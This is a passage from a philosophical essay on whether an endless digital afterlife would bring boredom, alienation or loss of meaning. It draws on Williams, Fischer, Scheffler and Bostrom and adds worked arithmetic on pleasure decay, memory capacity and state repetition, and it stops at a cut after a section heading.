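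*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four later experiments with 254 people that support the critics about motive. In the first, the researchers gave 70 participants four buttons, for a mild shock, a familiar one, a strong one and one of random strength. They set the familiar shock a little above the level each person had called slightly painful. If people wanted only to escape from thinking, they should have chosen the mild shock almost every time. But 62 of the 70 shocked themselves, most of them tried every button, and they rated the 15 minutes as slightly pleasant and moderately boring. Participants who were more bored gave themselves more shocks, but so did those who were more excited. In a later experiment, people kept shocking themselves even when the researchers helped them think of pleasant things.

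Curiosity and boredom may be less opposed than this dispute suggests. If boredom exists to make people look for something new, a bored person in an empty room will investigate whatever is there, including a button that causes pain. On that interpretation, the people in the experiments were responding to boredom much as they should, and none of them were close to despair.

Research on older people is a little closer to Williams's subject. *The association between boredom proneness, functional status, and views on ageing* (2025) reports a survey of geriatric patients, 30% of whom often or always found their activities repetitive or monotonous. Yet 98.3% did not need excitement to avoid feeling "half dead and dull", and 82.5% had no difficulty entertaining themselves. At least some of these patients must have led repetitive lives without the deadness that Elina felt, as Bortolotti and Nagasawa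 would expect. Persistent boredom in old age often comes from a loss of options. *Loneliness, boredom, and leisure in later life* (2026) lists illness, bereavement, a move into care and lack of transport as causes, and describes boredom and loneliness as making each other worse. An upload would escape most of these causes, unless its host restricted where it could go and whom it could see.

Confinement seems to affect boredom. Gurrieri and colleagues report that patients on closed psychiatric wards are more bored than those on open wards, though patients on closed wards may also be more seriously ill. During a stay, boredom tends to rise among patients with psychosis and fall among those with depression or addiction. *The association between boredom and mind-wandering weakens with increasing depressive symptom severity* (2026) reports that healthy people usually do something about boredom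 at once, whereas several psychiatric disorders are associated with stronger and longer-lasting boredom. Lasting boredom in people therefore looks more like a failure to respond to boredom than an accumulation of dull experiences. However, causation could run the other way, from lasting boredom to disorder, and nobody in these studies had lived for more than about a century.

### From minutes to millennia

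An eighty-year life is about 2.8 million times as long as the quarter-hour experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Predicting a lifetime from that experiment is therefore about as large an extrapolation as predicting 220 million years from a lifetime. The studies of older people cover as much time as anyone has lived, but they too are compatible with almost any view about the very long run.

Suppose that each year a contented person has one chance in 10,000 of sinking into lasting boredom. Over eighty years, fewer than one person in a hundred would be affected, and a psychologist could easily miss them or attribute their boredom to something else. Over 100,000 years, almost everybody would be affected. A survey that found nearly all old people content would not reveal whether this risk existed.

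It would then matter whether people recover. If each bout of boredom lasted ten years on average, a person would spend about ten years bored for every 10,000 years content, or roughly 0.1% of her life, and that share would not grow however long she lived. If nobody ever recovered, nearly everyone would eventually be bored permanently. Williams's argument depends on the second possibility, and his opponents' position depends on something like the first. Studies of ordinary lives can show that people recover from long periods of boredom at forty or seventy, but not whether anyone would recover at 40,000, after hundreds of earlier recoveries or with more memories than any human has ever had.

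How people bear a dull situation may depend heavily on whether they think it will end. Participants in boredom experiments know that the session will end, and old people know that they will die. An upload that cannot leave has no such expectation, so its situation differs in kind from theirs.

### When boredom amounts to suffering

Boredom is unpleasant by the usual definition, but the unpleasantness can be mild. Eder's participants were moderately bored but still had a slightly pleasant time on balance. If suffering means an experience bad enough that the person wants it to end, much boredom is not suffering.

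An acute wish to stop existing plainly involves suffering. Someone in that state may be in agony, grieving or severely depressed, and boredom may be part of it. Gurrieri and colleagues include suicidality among the conditions in which boredom appears, though the studies behind such associations rarely show that boredom is the cause. The wish can pass, as it does for Williams's man who considers suicide and decides to go on. Williams calls endless life intolerable, but he describes Elina's state as one of coldness, indifference and joylessness, which suggests flatness rather than torment. She stops living because she finds no reason to continue.

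A mild flatness would be easy to dismiss in a life of ordinary length. In a very long one it can outweigh a catastrophe. The simplest way to see this is to suppose that good and bad times add up:

total value of a period = average value per year × number of years

If a year of flatness counts as −1 and a year of torment as −100, then one year of torment followed by recovery totals −100, while 10,000 years of flatness total −10,000. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through those 10,000 years in ten years of outside time, and someone checking on it occasionally might see nothing alarming. If the flatness never ended, its total badness would grow without limit.

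Many philosophers deny that any amount of mild discomfort, however prolonged, could be as bad as a year of torture. Duration would still matter on their view, for reasons that don't depend on adding up the discomfort. Years of boredom replace years that could have been good. Boredom may also get worse, since *Loneliness, boredom, and leisure in later life* links persistent boredom with higher risks of depression and anxiety. And a slightly bored person has much less incentive to look for a way out than someone in torment, so they may let the boredom continue for another century.

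The arithmetic also depends on whether dullness is bad at all. If a quarter of an hour is moderately boring but slightly pleasant, it adds a little value, and the total value of an endless life made up of such periods would keep growing. A small error about whether a dull life is slightly better or slightly worse than nothing would hardly matter over eighty years, but it would determine whether an endless life was good or bad overall. Nobody has a measure precise enough to tell which side of that line a dull life falls on.

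Boredom also makes time seem to pass slowly, as Gurrieri and colleagues note. A bored upload running at high speed would have more subjective hours to get through, and each would seem longer.

### Too much change

The problem so far has been too much sameness. Williams remarks in passing that endlessly varied experiences would also leave Elina detached, but he never develops the point. Behrendt sees in this remark the opposite problem, too much variety.

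Behrendt gives the example of an elderly curmudgeon who complains that things are getting worse. She objects to small changes: local shops close, printed books disappear, small towns lose their character, and people stop caring about the music she grew up with. These changes don't prevent her from living as she likes, and she can still play her old records at home. But she has lost the company of people who value what she values, which Behrendt calls communal value scaffolding. She took it for granted whenever she made plans, and without it those plans seem pointless, even though she still wants the same things.

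A bored person may withdraw because nothing interests her any more, whereas a curmudgeon may withdraw because she still cares about things and wants to protect them from people who no longer value them. Withdrawing defeats the curmudgeon's purpose, since it leaves her with even fewer people who share her interests. The problem gets worse with age, because she has had more time to become attached to things and to lose them. Mitchell-Yellin warned of a similar danger, that of outliving the things one values.

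This is a problem for the usual replies to Williams. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer the fear of boredom by noting that new novels will always appear, but the curmudgeon dislikes the new novels. A world that changes quickly enough to keep one resident interested may change too quickly for another, and the same resident may be bored with some things and alienated from others. Behrendt allows that some people tolerate change much better than others, and she does not say that anyone must end up completely alienated. This makes her claim more modest than Williams's and easier to believe. The survey of geriatric patients offers a little evidence for optimism, since 82.5% of them rejected the idea that old age brings a loss of respect.

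A digital afterlife could reduce the danger, because much cultural change comes from one generation replacing another, and uploads who do not die are not replaced. A host could gather people who had grown up in the same decades and let them keep their bookshops. If everyone in such a community went on caring about the same things, Behrendt's curmudgeon would regain what she has lost, but her life would also come close to the unvarying one that Williams thought would bore her. A host would have to find out by trial whether there is a comfortable rate of change between these extremes, and whether it is the same for everyone in the same simulation.

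### Memories of a body

In *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?*, Ulatowski (2026) describes a kind of alienation particular to uploads. An exact digital replica of a person would have a mind full of offline content, such as weddings, the birth of children and what the person ate for breakfast on 22 June 1987. To go on living that person's life, the replica would have to understand this content, which requires knowing what it is like to have a body. Ulatowski argues that it could not know this, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that people cannot grasp until they have been through it. He thinks a digital immortal could no more conceive of life in a body than mortals can conceive of being immortal. Its mind would consist largely of memories that meant nothing to it, and he concludes that no person could live on indefinitely in this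 form.

Ulatowski's argument depends on treating the replica as a newcomer that has never had a body, because only then are the two cases he compares alike. A mortal has never been immortal, but if the upload is the person who died, it once had a body and ate that breakfast. Paul's point is that people must have certain experiences to know what they are like, and this upload has had them. Ulatowski would no doubt reject the assumption that the upload is the same person, but if we grant it, his conclusion that such a life is impossible no longer follows.

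A weaker version of the worry survives. People can remember an experience and still lose their full grasp of it. A man who last swam in the sea at twenty may know at eighty that he loved it but have trouble recalling why. An upload might come to remember all bodily experience this way. Most of what people care about involves experiences such as hunger, tiredness and the weight of a sleeping child, and if a simulation reproduced these poorly, the upload would want things it could name but no longer imagine. This may partly explain why so many of the people surveyed by Thornton and colleagues wanted a physical body. A good simulation of a body would help a great deal, as would occasional visits to the physical world through a machine with adequate senses. The seriousness of Ulatowski's problem therefore depends on how long the upload goes without anything resembling a body.

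### An upload that outpaces its family

A father whose daughter is still alive might be uploaded into a simulation that runs at 1,000 times normal speed. If she calls him every Sunday, he experiences about nineteen years between calls, and a sentence she speaks in ten seconds lasts nearly three hours for him.

He would have good reason to find the calls boring, however much he loved her. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* (2025) models boredom as resulting from too little information reaching the brain, and in each second he experiences, he receives a thousandth of the information she sends in one of hers. He could do other things while he waited for her to finish a word. This boredom is temporary, and he could relieve it by recording her and playing the recording back at normal speed, but he would then be listening to messages and no longer having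 a conversation.

The father's case reverses Behrendt's problem, in which a curmudgeon stays the same while the world moves on. His daughter mentions the same job and the same neighbours from one Sunday to the next, but he has lived nineteen years in between and may have changed a great deal. She is more likely than he is to feel left behind. People outside still share his old values, but they reply too slowly to sustain those values in him, so he will probably come to depend on his fellow uploads. Ulatowski's worry also gets stronger, because if the father died at eighty, his time in a body makes up about 7% of his life after one outside year and less than 1% after ten. When his daughter says that her back hurts, he may remember little more than the fact that he once had a bad back.

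He could ask the host to slow him down to his daughter's speed. They could then talk normally, and the forty years she has left would also be forty years for him. But if the other uploads kept to the faster speed, their society would go through a thousand years for every year of his. During each conversation with his daughter, his neighbours would live for weeks, and by her next birthday he might not understand their jokes. He would be in the curmudgeon's situation, but with society changing faster than any old person has ever had to endure. He would have to choose between losing touch with his daughter and losing touch with the other uploads, unless the whole simulation ran at the speed of the living, in which case neither problem would arise until the living died.

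He might try to avoid the choice by having the host pause him between calls. If he ran at normal speed for an hour every Sunday and not at all in between, he would never have to wait for her. But each call would seem to him to follow immediately from the last, though she would be a week older. He would live through her remaining forty years in 2,080 hours, hearing her grow old and die in about 87 days of his own time.

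## Repeatable pleasures and pursuits without end

A father who has his host pause him between Sunday calls never gets a break from talking to his daughter, and he might tire of it. If he lived through the weeks in between, he might look forward to every call. Fischer's reply to Williams relies on this difference. Williams's argument requires that each of a person's pursuits permanently stops engaging her after a finite time. Fischer denied this in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, a 1994 article that later appeared in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (Fischer, 2016).

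### Spacing and variety

Fischer grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Suppose a man who is afraid of heights climbs Mount Whitney to prove to himself that he can. He reaches the top, feels proud and deeply satisfied, and has no wish to climb that mountain or any other again. Winning a prize is often like this. Someone whose pleasures were all of this kind would eventually run out of them.

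Other pleasures satisfy a person completely at the time but leave her wanting them again later. Fischer calls these repeatable pleasures, and his examples include sex, good food, music and art. One example is André, who has loved goose liver since childhood. When he found a superb version in a small Swiss town, he stayed three extra days and ordered it every evening. Fischer's own favourite is Bach's second partita for solo violin. He admits that he can't explain what makes a pleasure repeatable, and that it varies from person to person.

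Even a repeatable pleasure grows dull if it comes too often, as lobster thermidor would three times a day. Fischer thinks Williams is wrong to look for a single activity that could fill eternity. Nobody expects one activity to fill a mortal life, and an immortal could also mix friendship, work, music and exercise. Fischer distinguishes three things people might mean by calling a hobby endlessly fascinating. It might reliably fascinate them whenever they take it up, it might be full of fascinating moments, or it might hold their attention at every moment for ever. He sees no reason to demand the third, since people happily accept mortal lives that contain long stretches of boredom. Beglin's point that a mistake about eternity would last for ever may justify asking for more assurance, but not for uninterrupted fascination.

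Fischer also answers Williams's worry that total absorption in an activity would threaten a person's identity. Someone absorbed in her work stops thinking about herself, but her experiences are still her own. According to an essay from the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler finds a deeper tension here. People want to go on living as themselves, yet they live best when something else absorbs them, and once their desires give out they are left with only their own selves, which are boring. Fischer's distinction removes some of this tension, because a pianist absorbed in a sonata is still herself, but it doesn't help a pianist who no longer wants to play.

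### How much rest a pleasure needs

Whether spacing out pleasures could keep boredom away for ever depends on how they recover. A woman who is awake for sixteen hours a day has 480 waking hours in thirty days. If her pleasures each lasted an hour and were fresh again after thirty days, 480 of them would fill her time, and she could repeat the list for ever. But if the rest each pleasure needed doubled with every repetition, no finite list would be enough. She could still hear the partita infinitely often, but the waits between hearings would grow to centuries and then millennia, as they would for everything else she enjoyed.

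A pleasure might also wear out very slowly. Suppose Fischer listens to the partita once a month and enjoys it 0.01% less each time. After sixty years he would have lost about 7% of his enjoyment, which he might not notice. After 100,000 hearings, or about 8,300 years, he would have less than a twenty-thousandth of his original enjoyment left. Nobody has listened to Bach for long enough to tell a perfectly repeatable pleasure from one that fades this slowly, so Fischer's confidence goes beyond his evidence. Equally, Williams's supporters can't show that all pleasures wear out.

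An upload could not renew its enjoyment of a pleasure by having itself paused, because it would wake with the last experience still fresh in its mind. It would have to live through the time between experiences or forget the last one.

*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception*, a paper broadly sympathetic to Fischer, reports two objections to him. The philosopher Brian Ribeiro calls Fischer's discussion "dreadfully myopic" because a billion years of enjoyment would use up none of eternity. This shows how much Fischer is claiming, but a large number of repetitions does not by itself make a pleasure fade. The other objection comes from a novel by Julian Barnes, in which people in heaven get whatever they want for thousands of years and all eventually ask to die. The narrator never tires of his breakfast, but that pleasure isn't enough to make him want to stay.

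### Having something to live for

Barnes's narrator can repeat the pleasure of breakfast indefinitely, but he still has no reason to go on living, because his desire for breakfast is only conditional. Fischer thinks that repeatable pleasures can also support categorical desires, and in some cases he must be right. André might well want to stay alive to eat that goose liver again. But not every repeatable pleasure supports a categorical desire, so Fischer needs some pleasures that never wear out and that people continue to regard as worth staying alive for.

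Tanyi and Karlander object that pleasure cannot meet Williams's desirability condition. To look forward to a future pleasure, I need only believe that I will be the one who feels it, whatever my character is by then. That is true of a warm bath, which almost anybody can enjoy, but much less so of the partita, because Fischer's love of it depends on tastes he has spent years developing. A future Fischer who had lost those tastes would get little out of the music.

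*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* cites the writer Andrew Solomon, who tried to lift himself out of a severe episode of depression by scheduling parties, time with friends, sex and things he had never done before. None of it gave him pleasure. He still knew how to space his pleasures, so that knowledge can't be all that protects people from boredom. The paper suggests that people also need a sense of their place or purpose in the whole of reality. Solomon's case shows that a good schedule would not help someone who had lost the capacity for pleasure, but because he was ill, it doesn't show that a healthy person would lose that capacity after enough repetitions.

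Hill's *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018) disputes Williams's view that people need something to live for. Hill accepts that a categorical desire is enough to make someone want to stay alive, but argues that Williams is wrong to assume that a person without one will want to die. He traces the mistake to a principle he calls Boredom By Default, that people become bored unless something prevents it. He compares this principle to Aristotle's belief that a moving object stops unless something pushes it. In Newton's physics, the object keeps moving until something stops it, and Hill thinks contentment may be similar. A serene person, who wants only to continue as she is, cannot become bored even if she does nothing.

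If Hill is right, Barnes's narrator could have gone on eating his breakfast without needing a reason. Williams doubted that a bare wish to continue could answer someone who asks whether to go on living, but a serene person does not ask that question. Serenity is less help to someone deciding now whether to become immortal. A historian who wants to survive to finish her book might find that an eternity of rest does little to serve that aim. She might not suffer in such a future, but it could still fail Williams's desirability condition.

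### Can anyone finish learning?

Fischer defends repetition, but an immortal would need less of it if new pursuits kept appearing. *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* reports Chappell's argument that nobody has shown that a person's possible activities are finite. Whether something counts as a repetition depends on how one describes it. A woman who climbs the same mountain twice by the same route may have done so in different weather. A defender of Williams could answer that such differences don't matter. If Elina is tired of falling in love with smooth, wealthy men, meeting one of a different nationality won't help. The paper recommends agnosticism about whether the differences that do matter ever run out.

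A single endless pursuit would make counting unnecessary. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) lists the pursuit of knowledge, love and friendship, and self-improvement as candidates. Tanyi and Karlander choose knowledge. They borrow the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that because people develop the tools for understanding a subject as they study it, they can't form a clear idea of what complete knowledge would be like. A physicist in 1700, for example, could not have wondered what quarks are made of. People who can't imagine completing a project are unlikely to be discouraged by the thought of completing it.

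Tanyi and Karlander distinguish acquisitive curiosity, which drives a person to collect knowledge, from observational curiosity, the wish to see what happens next. They worry that an acquisitive immortal would either pursue so many things that she lost any settled character, or become so single-minded that she had no character apart from her studies. Someone with observational curiosity can follow events from a distance and keep her other interests, and she has a reason to wait when she has nothing else to do. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines an immortal who masters every musical instrument and can begin again only when somebody invents a new one. Tanyi and Karlander reply that this immortal needs some curiosity about the future to get through the wait.

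Tanyi and Karlander admit that a desire might stop motivating someone before she satisfies it. People abandon unfinished crosswords, and an immortal might similarly stop caring what happens next even though plenty was still happening. They answer that nobody has shown that this must happen to everyone. This is enough to defeat a proof that boredom is inevitable, but it would not give Beglin's prospective immortal the assurance she wants.

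Observational curiosity also needs events to observe. A fast-running upload would experience years between one day's news from outside and the next. It would have more to observe in the lives of other uploads, if they run at a similar speed and its host lets it meet them.

### Heaven as progress

Christian theologians have faced the same problem about heaven. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa pictured the blessed as constantly striving towards God, like climbers who reach one peak and see another beyond it. Hill reports that this view is popular again, partly because it seems to answer the objection that heaven would be boring. The philosopher Eric Silverman argues that God is infinite, so the blessed will always have more of him to know and more union with him to enjoy.

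Hill finds these answers too vague. Painting a wall does not become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely long, and a person could list whole numbers for ever without finding it interesting. An endless supply of facts about God would be no better unless the facts were worth learning. He also doubts that endless progress towards union with God would feel like progress, because the blessed's approach must slow down if they get closer for ever without becoming identical with God.

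Suppose that each step closes half the remaining distance:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

If each step toward a goal covers half the remaining distance, the steps never end, but after twenty of them less than a millionth of the distance remains. Someone taking the next step might not be able to tell that she had moved. An immortal therefore needs steps that stay large enough to matter to her, and an infinite pursuit doesn't guarantee this. Hill allows that a better account of what the blessed learn might supply that guarantee.

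### Fun theory and its missing proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked a secular version of the question in 2009. In a series of essays on what he called fun theory, he wondered how much fun the universe contains and whether people would ever run out of it. He thought that an infinite amount of fun would require an infinite amount of novelty. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to state the problem formally. They represent a mind by one string of symbols and a piece of information by another, and define a function that takes both:

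fun(mind, information) = true if access AND (novelty OR process)

The access clause requires that the mind have the intelligence, time and resources to turn the information into knowledge. The mind must also satisfy at least one of the other two clauses. It satisfies the novelty clause if it has never turned that information into knowledge before, and the process clause if it enjoys working the information out, whether or not the information is new.

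A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods satisfies the novelty clause. Euler satisfied the process clause when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, which he already knew from Euclid. An upload might satisfy both by moving into a body that could swim in Jupiter's atmosphere, an idea Ziesche and Yampolskiy take from Richard Loosemore. Routine dishwashing satisfies neither. The function needs two inputs because the same film may delight one person and bore another.

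Ziesche and Yampolskiy then ask whether, for every human mind, there are infinitely many pieces of information that make the function true. They could not prove this, or even that the number is infinite across all possible minds, and they think it almost certain that some human minds have only a finite amount of fun available. They settle for the more modest view that the supply is vast and that technology is increasing it. They add that a more intelligent mind might find old challenges too easy but could understand many things that had been beyond it.

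Their definition of fun is also too broad. It counts any new information that a mind can understand, so reading an unfamiliar telephone directory would qualify. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that much novelty is boring. If they required the mind to enjoy the new information, an endless supply of information would no longer imply an endless supply of fun.

An immortal would have reason to worry even if the supply were proven infinite. She might have to get through a thousand dull things to reach one she enjoyed, then a million to reach the next. The function also holds her mind fixed, although everything she learns changes it. Each new version of her would need to find enough to enjoy, and might not enjoy what delighted an earlier one.

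### When discoveries get smaller

In *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which advanced technology makes human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. According to passages quoted in a review on steve.blog, he thinks people in such a world would reach diminishing returns "quite quickly", with each extra year of life bringing less interest than the one before. He predicts that objective interestingness will peak around the development of machine superintelligence, remain very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall below the levels of the most stagnant periods of history. By then people or machines may already have made the most important discoveries.

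Interest can decline in this way without ever running out. Suppose that the hundredth year of a life is a hundredth as interesting as the first, the thousandth year a thousandth as interesting, and so on. The total then grows without limit, but very slowly. If the first year counts as one unit, the first century provides about 5.2 units and the following 9,900 years only about 4.6. This person would always have something new to discover but would still be bored, because what matters to her is how interesting each year is, not the infinite total.

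The reviewer on steve.blog rejects the assumption that discovery must slow down. He argues that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so each idea increases the number of combinations left to explore. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs, and one more idea adds another thousand. The number of combinations grows, but most are worthless, and the reviewer doesn't show that the valuable ones keep pace. Bostrom allows that people might never run out of material if they studied or painted constantly changing patterns, but he adds that other minds would do it far more efficiently.

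People still play chess even though machines play it better, so being outdone by a machine need not spoil an activity. Bostrom also measures how objectively interesting a life is, which may differ from how interesting it feels to the person living it. He suggests that residents of a digital afterlife could set themselves challenges, and that culture and personal relationships might give them other purposes. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions the "gift of purpose" that a person receives when a friend needs her in particular to do something. A discovery that interests few people could matter a great deal to a friend who asked for it.

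The need for purpose might itself disappear. In a 2024 review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose and complains that Bostrom treats this as a minor detail. He expects his own feelings about having a purpose to change a great deal over millions of years. He may be right, but Williams would ask whether a person who values purpose now has any reason to want the life of a successor who has given it up.

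### What must happen in infinite time

The philosopher Iain Thomson wrote an essay against immortality with James Bodington for a 2014 volume on uploaded minds. He returned to the subject in *Why It Is Better for a Dasein Not to Live Forever* (Thomson, 2024), where he argues that any event that remains possible, however unlikely, is certain to happen given infinite time. He thinks this creates insuperable problems for the most popular technological routes to immortality.

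The principle holds if the event's probability stays the same, but not if it shrinks fast enough. An upload's yearly risk of death shrinks this way when its host keeps adding independent backups. If someone's risk of becoming permanently bored were one in a thousand in her first century and halved in each century after that, her chance of ever suffering it would be less than one in 500. Whether the risk would fall or rise with age is unknown.

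The same principle applies to good events. If a bored immortal always has some fixed chance of recovering, she will certainly recover eventually. Thomson's argument should therefore make people fear bad events that nobody can reverse, because one occurrence would be enough. For example, an upload might permanently lose the ability to enjoy anything, or its host might decide never to let it go.

Thomson also thinks that profound experiences sometimes lose their appeal when repeated. He finds lasting meaning in working out what such an experience only partly revealed, as the German philosopher Martin Heidegger did throughout his life with an early insight about death. This gives Fischer another way to defend the partita. A violinist might return to it for centuries because she had not finished understanding it, even if the pleasure of hearing it had faded. Thomson describes the riches Heidegger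 found as "seemingly inexhaustible", but Heidegger explored them for only one lifetime.

### A life without danger

Scheffler thinks we can learn little about immortality as such from Williams's argument. If a person has a limited number of categorical desires, she will exhaust them in a finite time, so the problem concerns very long lives whether or not they end. The IEET essay points out that this would be as true of someone who tired of life at 342,000 as of Elina at 342. Scheffler argues against immortality separately, on the grounds that human values depend on death.

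*Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) divides Scheffler's argument into three objections, about the shape of a life, risk and urgency. Scheffler claims that a life needs a beginning, a middle and an end because people decide what is worth doing partly by the stage they have reached. He also claims that danger, loss and safety get their meaning from the possibility of death, and that people learn to value some things above others because they don't have time for everything. He has in mind an immortal who cannot die under any circumstances, so his argument applies more directly to compelled immortality than to a life one can choose to end.

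Oskam and Buben answer the objection about shape by arguing that people experience time as a continuous flow and divide it into stages afterwards, as the French philosopher Henri Bergson held. An immortal could do that too. Death doesn't complete a life anyway, since it usually interrupts several projects. This answers Scheffler's claim that a life needs an end to be intelligible, but people also use stages to plan ahead. A woman of forty who wants children knows that she can't wait until she is sixty. An upload might need another way to decide when to do things.

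Their answer about risk is stronger. An immortal could not lose her life, but she would still have a great deal to lose. If she lost someone's affection, she might regret it for ever, whereas death ends a mortal's regrets. On urgency, they build on Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's point about expiring opportunities by adding that nobody can do everything at once. They also cite Preston Greene, who expects that immortals would still prefer good experiences sooner and bad ones later, and so would have a reason not to postpone what they enjoy.

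The first residents of a digital afterlife would also have grown up expecting to die, so mortality would have helped form their values. Scheffler would need to show that those values would fade once the danger had gone. A man who learned courage as a firefighter may still admire it thirty years after he last entered a burning building. Someone born in the simulation would be a better test of Scheffler's claim.

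In his master's thesis, *Death and Value Reignition*, Anderson (2014) judges invulnerability more harshly. He thinks that anyone who lives long enough will probably lose interest in life, but that a mortal can always recover because the sense that time is running out revives her desires. An immortal lacks that sense, and her life would eventually become like an interactive video game, and then predictable, boring and without value. Invulnerability would also remove many of the ethical concerns that matter to people, since nobody could save her life and she could not risk it for someone else.

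On Anderson's definition an upload is mortal, because something could destroy the machine it runs on. He accepts that a finite life of 100 million years could be a good one. But at every moment of an endless life, a person has lived for only a finite time. If she could recover her interest in life at the age of 100 million with death still a billion years away, she should also be able to recover it if she will never die, unless the prospect of death is what restores it. It seems very unlikely that such a distant death would have that effect.

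The comparison with a video game doesn't settle whether such a life would lack value, either. Players care about games where they cannot really die, and they care about their teammates. But most can stop playing and return to a life where other things matter.

### Stakes by rule

A host could restore danger by making death in the simulation real, deleting every copy of an upload that fell from a simulated cliff. This would satisfy Scheffler, but the upload would lose its immortality, since if it kept climbing at the same risk it would eventually fall. The upload would keep some chance of living for ever only if it made its climbs safer and safer or eventually stopped climbing.

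The host could instead make its residents believe that they might die. Scheffler says that people's recognition of their mortality shapes their values, and Oskam and Buben report Greene's observation that, if so, the appearance of scarcity might be enough. They doubt that Scheffler means to allow this. The deception would also be hard to maintain. If an upload and all its neighbours reached 10,000 years old despite the dangers they believed in, they would have good reason to suspect that nobody could die.

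Rules could create other losses without deceiving or killing anyone. A host might refuse to restore broken sculptures, replay lost matches or let residents return to an earlier save. A sculptor would then have to handle her work carefully, because a mistake would be permanent. This seems enough to make her care what happens, since people often care intensely about things that don't threaten their lives.

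Whether a loss is real depends on who can suspend the rules, and when. If the sculptor can restore a broken statue whenever she likes, she loses nothing by dropping it, and it stays broken only if she chooses. If she gives up that power before she starts, breaking the statue is a real loss, though her host may still be able to restore it. The risk is then real for her but not for the host, as with many risks that employers and governments impose on people now.

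Some stakes remain even when a person can cancel them. A marathon runner can take a taxi to the finish at any time, but then she would not have run the marathon. Using the way out forfeits what she wanted, so having it doesn't make her effort pointless. But a climber who can cancel gravity halfway through a fall is not risking her life, so she cannot show courage by climbing, though she can still show skill. A simulated world with an off switch could therefore preserve achievement much more easily than bravery.

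Other people would be a more reliable source of stakes than rules. If one upload betrays another, they don't have to invent the loss, and neither can restore the friendship by changing a setting unless the host is willing to edit the other. But Oskam and Buben's point about regret suggests that such losses would weigh most on an upload that could never leave. If a host made every loss irreversible to keep its residents interested, they might care about what happened to them for a few centuries but go on grieving for ever.

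## Forgetting and repetition in a finite mind

An upload could grieve forever only if it kept remembering what it had lost. If its memory has a fixed size and it keeps having new experiences, it will have to give up old memories to make room, and eventually it will also have to repeat itself. Some philosophers welcome this, because nobody can tire of something they have forgotten.

### Why a fixed memory must repeat

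Each bit of a computer's memory is either 0 or 1, so a machine with n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. Suppose the machine is deterministic, meaning each state fixes the next one, and closed, meaning nothing reaches it from outside. If it has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has gone through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has repeated. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so the machine is in a loop that it cannot leave.

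A machine with three bits has eight states, which can stand for the numbers 0 to 7. Suppose that at each step it squares its number, adds one, and keeps the remainder after dividing by eight. If it starts at 0, it runs as follows:

0 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 2 → 5 → ...

On the fourth step the machine returns to 2, then alternates between 2 and 5 for ever. It never reaches 3, 4, 6 or 7. A machine that runs for ever therefore need not pass through every state its memory could hold, and an upload would not have to live every life that its memory could represent. A machine that counted upwards would use all eight states and return to 0 on the eighth step, completing the longest cycle that three bits allow.

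Suppose, for illustration, that an upload and its simulated world take up 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. The number of possible states is about 1 followed by 301 trillion zeros. If the machine took a billion billion steps a second, the longest it could run before repeating, in seconds, would have only 18 fewer zeros. The loop could begin sooner, as it did with three bits. Under a rule picked at random, the number of steps before the machine repeated itself would typically be about the square root of the number of states, which is still about 1 followed by 150 trillion zeros. The argument is sound, but it has no useful implications for an upload's first trillion years.

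Avoiding exact repetition is also surprisingly cheap. To go through a given number of steps without repeating a state, a machine needs at least that many states, so:

memory needed in bits ≥ log₂ (elapsed steps)

To avoid repeating a state, a machine needs one more bit of memory each time its running time doubles. At 10¹⁵ steps a second, a billion years would require only 105 bits, which a simple counter could supply. An upload might live through the same day over and over while the machine's counter showed a new number each time, and no state of the whole machine would ever recur. Growing memory therefore doesn't guarantee that an upload will experience anything new.

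An upload that receives news from outside is not a closed system, so it could return to an earlier state of mind and then develop differently because the news was different. Its mind would still have to revisit old states eventually, but it need not repeat them in the same order forever.

Whether a memory could grow for ever depends on physics. Digital storage needs matter, so a finite supply of matter would limit it. An analogue store might avoid this limit. In a universe that keeps expanding, the angle between two receding stars could in principle record more digits over time, though the number of digits would grow only logarithmically. A person with such a memory could store as much between the ages of 1,000 and 2,000 as between one million and two million. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues, more pessimistically, that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information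 and so perform only finitely many distinct computations. If consciousness is a form of computation, it concludes, conscious life cannot be eternal. On that view every upload's life will end, but it could still last long enough for forgetting to matter.

### How long memories last

Forgetting begins much earlier than exact repetition. If an upload deletes its oldest memories first, a simple division shows how long each one lasts:

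retention time = memory capacity ÷ yearly intake

An upload that could store 10¹⁵ bits of memories and took in 10¹² bits per subjective year would keep each memory for 1,000 subjective years. If it ran at 1,000 times normal speed, it would forget each memory after one calendar year. A woman who died and was uploaded at 80 would have lost every memory of life in a body by the subjective age of 1,080.

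She could protect her most important memories, but she would eventually have to stop protecting new ones. If she permanently kept 1% of each year's intake, the protected memories would fill her whole capacity after 100,000 years.

Memories could also lose detail gradually instead of disappearing all at once. Suppose the space each year's memories occupy halves every century. However long she lived, her memories would take up at most about 145 years' worth of intake, which is less than a sixth of her capacity. But a year that began as a trillion bits would shrink to about one bit after 4,000 years, which could record only the answer to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the year had been good.

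### The goldfish pool

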